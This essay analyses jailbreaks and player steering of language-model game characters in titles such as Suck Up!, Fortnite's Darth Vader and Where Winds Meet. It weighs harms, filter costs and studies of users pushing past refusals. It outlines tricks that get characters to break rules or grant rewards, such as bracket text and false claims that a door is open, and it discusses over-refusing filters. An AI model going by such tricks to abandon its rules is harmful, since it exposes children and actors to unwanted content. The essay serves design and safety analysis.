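Some developers have avoided part of the problem by making persuasion the game itself. In Proxima's *Suck Up!*, released on 12 December 2023 according to Know Your Meme, the player is a vampire who has to talk residents into letting him into their homes. The player is supposed to fool the residents, so a character who falls for an absurd story is working as intended. Clips of these exchanges also publicized the game. In Naavik's *Finding Success with AI Agents and Content Creators*, Proxima's founder, Ran Mo, put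 the game's audience at a few hundred million streams.

Such a game still has to protect its win condition. A player can reasonably have the vampire pose as a plumber, but shouldn't be able to win by typing that the door is already open and getting the model to agree. In *Vampire Game Where You Convince LLM to Let You In*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Gabriel, one of the developers, describes a "trust system" that lets the team adjust the difficulty without restricting the model too much, so residents can still surprise players by swearing or suddenly shutting the door.

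Gabriel doesn't explain how the game calculates trust, but a simple system could work like this. The model rates how convincing each message is from −2 to 2, the game's code adds up the ratings, and the door opens when the total reaches 5. The code also lowers any rating above 2 to 2, so a player who tricks the model into awarding 100 points still needs at least two more good messages. This limit keeps the game from ending too quickly, but it doesn't keep it varied, because a phrase that always earns 2 points would open every door in three messages. Giving the residents different fears and weaknesses would help prevent this.

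gallorob, in *Prompt Override*, describes a puzzle game that comes even closer to a real jailbreak. The player rewrites parts of the prompt of an AI system called NeuralSys. If NeuralSys decides that a change clashes with its rules, it logs an error and restores the old text, and too many errors end the game. The game therefore depends on the model to judge consistently whether a trick is good enough.

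A model may reject a bad trick nine times and accept it the tenth, so without a limit on errors, players could do as well by repeating a bad trick as by devising a clever one. The limit can't help much if players can restart immediately from the same point.

*Retail Mage*, a multiplayer game from Jam & Tea Studios, gives players a broader goal. *Video game studios are powering up NPCs with AI* (Parvini, 2024) reports that players work in a magical furniture shop and try to earn five-star reviews from customers. They can also take chairs apart or tear a page from a book to write a customer a note. Michael Yichao, a co-founder of the studio, watched players turn the shop "into a bit of a dating sim" by flirting with customers, and enjoyed seeing the game respond. Epic's rules wouldn't let a developer design a shop for that purpose, but in *Retail Mage* it counts as good play.

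The reviews still need some protection. If players can flatter a customer into giving five stars without buying anything, they have little reason to use the rest of the shop. The game could base part of the score on whether the customer left with the right furniture, and the rest on the customer's mood. Because players share the shop, the game also has to stop them from wrecking the stock or turning customers against a colleague, unless everyone has agreed to play that way.

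In *AI Says*, which Sweden's Duck Milk Studios scheduled for release on 3 November 2026, the player gives instructions rather than persuading anyone. The player can see the spikes and hydraulic hammers ahead, but the AI that controls the test subject can't, so telling it to walk forward without saying where to stop may kill the subject. "Ambiguity is the challenge," the studio's head, David Marquardt, told Bannier (2026), in *‘AI Says’ choose your words carefully*. Players get better grades for using fewer prompts and losing fewer test subjects. Putting a whole route into one long command saves prompts but gives the AI more to misunderstand.

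This is the safest of these designs, because the AI turns commands into game actions and doesn't generate the game's content. As long as the available actions are ordinary ones such as walking and stopping, players can't get the test subject through a wall by rewording a command. The studio also has less reason to worry about what the AI might say.

The other games still need limits on content, but these can vary with the character. Most residents in *Suck Up!* may swear, but Gabriel promises that one of them, Granda Maude, never does. Her restraint is part of the joke, so making her swear spoils the character in a way that making her neighbour swear does not. Slurs and sexual content involving children would be unacceptable from either of them, however persuasive the player was.

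### Delay, dullness and private talk

Gabriel writes that preventing the model's mistakes usually takes several passes, which can stretch a reply to five or ten seconds, while *Suck Up!* answers in one or two and is "usually pretty accurate". Favouring speed is sensible for a comic game, since a joke is rarely funny after a ten-second pause and a resident who contradicts herself may be funny anyway. But a character who talks to children about self-harm should use the extra passes despite the delay.

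The team also planned to send replies to players while the model was still writing them. This makes a character seem to respond faster, but it conflicts with an output filter that checks the whole reply first. A filter could instead check one sentence at a time, although it would sometimes release the harmless opening of a reply before reaching the part it should block.

Extra checks also cost money. *Suck Up!* runs its model on a server and charges one token for every exchange with a character. The Magic Rain's *‘Suck Up!’ Is A Vampire Game That Uses A.I* says the 10,000 tokens included with the game last 40 to 50 hours, which works out to 200 to 250 exchanges an hour. Using a second model to judge every reply would add to the cost of each exchange.

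Filters also block harmless play. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of harmless replies, a player who hears 30 replies in an evening has about a 26% chance of at least one needless interruption. If only one reply in 100,000 is forbidden, that filter blocks about 1,000 harmless replies for every forbidden one it catches. Epic's actual error rate could be much higher or lower. In the forum thread *Epic Developer Assistant*, one user complains of constant refusals to answer ordinary questions about the game engine, but the thread is about a different Epic tool.

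A character can hide a single blocked reply by changing the subject in its own voice, but broad content rules are harder to hide. A medieval innkeeper who can't mention ale will seem odd however smoothly he avoids it, and a player may well take his evasions as a challenge.

The loss of privacy is the hardest drawback to judge. Epic Games' *Why did I receive a Text Reporting Update message notification in Fortnite* explains that since November 2025, Epic has automatically detected talk of self-harm, child endangerment and real-world violence in text chat between players and sent it for review. This detection is always on in conversations with anyone under 18, and confirmed violations can lead to bans and police involvement. Epic describes nothing similar for conversations with characters, and it keeps those transcripts only when a player makes a report. If a child tells a character that she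 wants to hurt herself, the character should tell her where to get help, but an adult may never find out.

Automatic reporting would reach some of these children. It would also send Epic many conversations that players thought were private, and many of these would be fiction, because people often tell game characters about murders and plots. A platform that wanted to try this could start with self-harm alone, tell players clearly, and have a person read each exchange before anyone acted on it.

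## Whether the jailbreaks threaten what the product is for

People who worry about jailbroken characters may have any of three problems in mind: a user who steers a character may spoil the product for herself, harm other people, or make the product impossible to keep selling because its owner loses customers, licences or lawsuits. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. For example, a player who got Darth Vader to swear in Fortnite probably enjoyed it, but a child in the same squad may have heard something his parents would object to. Epic Games quickly released hotfixes and kept using the technology.

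### The case that jailbreaks are a threat

The argument that jailbreaks defeat a product's purpose has three premises: people want that particular character, almost anyone can make it act out of character, and the owner is responsible for whatever it does next.

The first premise is most plausible for a famous character. Ryza is one of the most popular protagonists of the *Atelier* games (Haddick 2026, *Popular RPG Series Turns Female Protagonist Into AI Companion*), so fans who open the app want her in particular. The premise is less plausible for a previously unknown shopkeeper. Users of a live character also want to be free to say what they like to it, and that freedom lets them steer it.

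In *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what players gain and lose from this freedom. They built a small game about organising a campus festival and randomly assigned 130 players to one of two versions. In one, players typed freely to characters run by GPT-4.1-mini, and in the other they chose lines from a menu and got scripted replies. Players rated the free-form version higher for autonomy (5.74 against 5.07) but lower for usability (5.41 against 6.10) and trust (5.47 against 5.85). They rated the overall experience 5.65 in the free-form version and 5.82 in the menu version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

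When the researchers asked all 130 players about the advantages of language-model characters, 90 mentioned freedom, though half of the players had used only the scripted version. A developer who protects a character by restricting what players can say removes what they seem to value most about it. The complaints were mostly about effort, lack of guidance and instability, and the study wasn't about jailbreaks. Some of the lost trust may also come from having to type, since the two versions differed in that as well. Even so, accidental role breaks are probably a bigger threat to users' enjoyment than deliberate ones, because they let down players who were role-playing in earnest, while a player who breaks a character on purpose gets roughly what she expected.

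There is better evidence for the second premise, at least for attempts. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. Over a quarter said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had deliberately refused. Many of the others had never been refused anything. Of the 351 people who had been refused, about two-thirds said they had tried to get past the refusal.

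Not all of these people were attackers in the ordinary sense. One wanted help with a gory scene in a book, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless question. The survey concerned general chatbots such as ChatGPT and didn't ask how often the attempts worked. It is evidence that a great many users will push when a character says no, but not that any of them can succeed. With a popular character, though, most users don't need to find a trick themselves, because somebody else will post one.

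Whether the owner is held responsible depends on what users get the character to do. Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot with the persona of a female college student, comes closest to being a character that users forced out of service. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Luda became popular nationwide in early 2021, users drew it into hate speech and other controversial subjects, and the service then closed for a long time for repairs and rebranding. But Luda's maker also faced complaints about training it on people's private messages, so the closure can't be blamed on steering alone.

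Most of Luda's users may not have been trying to jailbreak the character. Choi and colleagues studied 609 conversations posted on a fan forum, and 300 of them were casual chat with no testing purpose. Another 109 were technical tests, 59 were attempts to tame the character or treat it as a dating game, and 51 involved hate speech or harassment. Like the clips of Vader, these posts don't show how often conversations went wrong, but the service still closed, which suggests that a minority of users can be enough to bring about a shutdown.

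Companion apps have faced lawsuits and new laws, mainly over children. A studio, by contrast, is unlikely to be sued because a gate guard character gave away a pass. The third premise holds for some products and hardly at all for others, so the argument can't show that jailbreaks threaten language-model characters in general.

### The case that jailbreaks are play

The opposing argument is that the user chose the result, people have always enjoyed breaking systems, and the rest of the product survives. In *Where Winds Meet*, a player told the guard Zhao Dali that their child had died and found his replies "kind of hilarious", PC Gamer reports. In *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature*, De Meo praises the characters partly because of such exchanges.

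Game scholars have written about this pleasure for decades. In *I Fought the Law*, Aarseth examined how real players relate to the ideal player that a game implies, and called play against a game's design "a symbolic gesture against the tyranny of the game". Jørgensen (2022) quotes that phrase in *Transgressive Play*, a survey of the subject, and also describes David Myers's idea of an exploit, in which players break the rules while still engaging with the game's code. They violate the game's spirit and manipulate its rules instead of following them. Writing in brackets that a character's lost brothers have appeared fits that description very well.

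Most people interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) said they broke chatbots for fun, though many were also worried about the technology and wanted to expose its faults. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, entertainment, curiosity about limits and wanting particular information were about equally common reasons. The researchers suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of this behaviour better than "jailbreaking". Some developers have made a game of it. *Large Language Models and Games* (2024) mentions Gandalf, in which the player tricks a language model into revealing a password.

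Some purists believe that players can spoil a game for themselves by breaking it. They told the researcher Mia Consalvo that beating a game by anything other than merit is cheating and takes away the satisfaction of solving a hard puzzle, according to the Museum of Play. The games site CPG similarly argues, about *Where Winds Meet*, that easy rewards are a problem for developers who want meaningful interactions. Players who know that the bracket trick works on every character may well find it harder to care about the characters' troubles, such as lost brothers.

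But players can manage this risk themselves. One player quoted in Consalvo (2009) used cheat codes only after playing through a game once. Consalvo's interviewees disagreed about what cheating was and when it was acceptable, so developers can't assume that players share their view of an exploit. *On Digital Cheating* (2016) argues that a new way of bending the rules often isn't cheating until somebody tries it and the community decides against it. Players of *Where Winds Meet* don't seem to have decided against brackets, and one players' guide recommends them.

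Tanenbaum (2013), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Gamer*, questions whether subversive players are as common as designers fear. She argues that most players have several aims at once and move between them. When she plays *Grand Theft Auto IV* alone, she mostly completes missions, but with friends watching she goes looking for trouble with the police. An audience probably has the same effect on people who talk to characters. Streaming a conversation with Vader gives people a reason to make him swear that they wouldn't have alone, and the streams are also what outsiders see.

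Tanenbaum worries mainly about how designers respond when they expect players to subvert the story. In what she calls Lockdown, they block anything that might derail it. In Sandbox, they give up most of the story to leave players free. She thinks both do damage, and that distrust encourages the behaviour designers fear. Some players say the boatmen in *Where Winds Meet* came to talk only about boats, which would be a small case of Lockdown. Her argument draws on design theory and her own play, not on a count of players, so it can't establish how many people set out to wreck a character. But it gives a reason to consider the damage done by precautions as well as by jailbreaks.

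These scholars don't excuse everything players do. Jørgensen uses the term "transgressive play" to describe behaviour, not to praise it, and discusses Jaakko Stenros's category of one-sided social play, in which only one of the people involved sees what is happening as a game. A squadmate who hears Vader use a slur may not see it as a game. Stenros also has a category for acts that remain unacceptable even when everyone knows they are play.

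Consalvo (2005), in *Rule Sets, Cheating, and Magic Circles*, defends the player more strongly. She objects to judging what people do in games by the rules of everyday life, because that takes away the experimental quality of their choices. Her argument fits Zhao's imaginary child, but it depends on the consequences staying inside the game, and she recognised that games were already spilling over into daily life. A clip of James Earl Jones's voice saying a slur has consequences outside the game. Engadget reports that she advised designers to make exploits a natural part of play in single-player games, while for multiplayer games she discussed ways for players to police one another.

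The last premise, that the rest of the product survives, depends on how much the product offers besides conversation. *Where Winds Meet* still has its fighting and its large map after a player has made Zhao cry. In a companion app, though, conversation is nearly the whole product, so a user who can no longer believe in her companion has little else to come back for.

### Four questions about a case

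Neither argument holds everywhere, so a developer has to look at particular cases. The developer can distinguish most of them by asking who receives the character's reply, what the character can grant, whose name or likeness it carries, and whether the user is a child or in distress.

| Case | Who receives the reply | What the character can grant | Name or likeness | Child or user in distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
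| Friendship tricks in *Where Winds Meet* | The player | Small regular gifts | The game's own characters | Not usually, as far as anyone knows |
| Vader's swearing | The squad, then anyone who sees the clip | Nothing | Disney's villain, Jones's voice | Children may be listening |
| Ryza's explicit replies | The user, unless he posts them | Nothing beyond the scene | Koei Tecmo's heroine, a living actress's voice | Depends on the user |
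| Sexual role-play by Meta's assistant as John Cena | The user | Nothing | A living celebrity's voice | A tester posing as a 14-year-old |
| Replika praising a plan to eat nothing | The user | Approval of the plan | The user's own companion | A simulated user with an eating disorder |

The tricks in *Where Winds Meet* seem nearly harmless. FRVR's *Where Winds Meet devs reiterate they will remain “free from pay-to-win”* reports that the studio, Everstone, has committed to "not selling power", so what a character can grant matters less than it otherwise would. If Everstone sold points of Musicality, it would lose a sale whenever a player got one by lying to a guard, and players who had paid could fairly complain.

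The problem with Vader falls under the first and third questions. The player chose to make him swear, but her squadmates and Jones's family didn't. The same swear word would hardly matter if an original character said it to an adult playing alone.

The fourth question should override the others, because its answer can change what they mean. Privacy usually makes a jailbreak less serious, since nobody else has to hear the reply, but it makes one more serious when the user is a child or wants to starve herself, since nobody is there to notice. In these cases we also can't treat the result as the user's choice. A 14-year-old can't consent to sexual role-play, even if she asks for it, and someone in a crisis may ask for exactly what will hurt her.

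Ryza is a harder case because the answers conflict. Suppose a healthy adult who isn't in distress talks her into an explicit scene, alone at home, and never shows it to anyone. He gains nothing that other players had to work for. Three of the answers suggest that the developer should leave him alone, but the fourth doesn't, because the app can read Ryza's lines in the voice of the actress Yuri Noguchi.

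Noguchi can object even if nobody else ever hears the scene. Koei Tecmo has a weaker objection in the private case, because its interest is mainly in the character's reputation, and a scene nobody else sees does little to harm that. The app could protect Noguchi by refusing to voice any explicit lines, even if its text filter were fairly relaxed. Meta did something similar when it limited explicit audio in its celebrities' voices. How explicit the text may be would then be a matter of taste and contract for Koei Tecmo, and a strict limit would be reasonable but not morally urgent.

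Zotomayor reported that the warning from SpiralAI, the app's developer, also covered copying voice files. That offence is different from jailbreaking, because a person who has the files can make Noguchi appear to say anything, anywhere, long after SpiralAI has fixed the chatbot.

### What companies did next

Companies mostly aren't withdrawing these products, which suggests that jailbreaks haven't made them untenable. Epic opened its technology to Fortnite's outside developers about 14 months after the Vader clips. SpiralAI took its app abroad within weeks of its warning and then offered the underlying technology to other companies. *Where Winds Meet* is due to get its largest expansion since launch on PlayStation 5 on 25 December, according to Kicevski (2026), in *Where Winds Meet's Jiangnan Region Will Bring Over 15,000 NPCs to Hangzhou*. It isn't clear how many of the more than 15,000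 NPCs will hold open conversations.

These decisions show that the companies found the cost of jailbreaks tolerable, but not that it was small. Suppose one studio earns $10 million a year from live characters, while jailbreaks cost it $7 million in staff time, filters and lost players. Another earns $1 million from its characters and loses $50,000 to jailbreaks. Both studios keep their characters, so an outsider can't tell from that decision how much jailbreaks cost either one.

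A company also considers mainly the harm it suffers itself. If a child hears a slur, or an actor dislikes what a character says in his voice, the harm affects Epic's decision only if it leads to complaints, lawsuits or lost business. A company can also accept considerable harm to itself if it expects large gains or believes strongly in the technology. According to the headline of GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite lead says AI use is being "discussed internally"*, Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, has declared that "Epic is all in on AI". A company that thinks this way would probably tolerate many embarrassing clips.

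Epic also didn't release the same product again. It barred outside developers from making romantic partners and kept live conversations off brand islands. The 36 characters it gave ready-made voices in July are all Fortnite originals, according to 3DM, so none is a film studio's villain or has a famous dead actor's voice. These restrictions cover much of the danger described under the third and fourth questions. They suggest that Epic considered a talking Vader too risky to repeat on thousands of islands it didn't control, although it hasn't said so. The characters may not stay separate from actors' performances, since Epic also says it wants to work with actors' guilds to give them their original *Battle Royale* voices.

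Companies that withdrew products or features mostly did so over concerns about children or romance. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, and Replika removed erotic role-play, then restored it for older accounts. Neither company was mainly responding to users who had got around a filter. Luda, withdrawn in 2021, remains the clearest case of a product being pulled after users steered its character. The record probably leaves out some failures, because a studio has little reason to announce that it dropped an idea for a character after disliking what testers got it to say.

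Reviews and player numbers are just as hard to interpret. *Where Winds Meet* had ten million pre-registrations and a divided reception at launch, but PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* didn't attribute the poor ratings to the chatbots. Within days, nearly 80% of its Steam reviews were positive, according to Gamepressure, and PC Gamer reported about 190,000 people playing at once. So the tricks didn't stop the game from succeeding. They may have attracted players, put some off or made no difference, and the figures don't show which, because people also came for the sword fighting and because the game was free.

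Some of the opposition has nothing to do with jailbreaks. PC Gamer quotes someone who decided not to download *Where Winds Meet* after learning that it had AI chatbots. In June 2026, the lead developer of *Vampire Survivors* said he was "reviewing" a crossover with Fortnite hours after its announcement, as Epic expanded its use of generative AI (McCrae (2026), *Hours after announcing a Vampire Survivors crossover with Fortnite*). Both would presumably have objected even to a character that nobody could jailbreak. A company that blames jailbreaks for such losses will spend money on filters that can't win these people back.

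No one seems to have published the figures that would settle whether jailbreaks hurt these products commercially, such as refunds to players who met a broken character or cancellations after a viral clip. Research on enjoyment has a similar gap. According to *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025), earlier studies show that players notice contradictions quickly, but not when or why they forgive them.

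A studio could test whether a harmless trick, such as the brackets, helps keep players by patching it for a randomly chosen half of them. If more of the other half were still talking to the characters a month later, the trick was helping. Comparing players who break a character with those who don't would be misleading, because those who do are probably keener on the game already.
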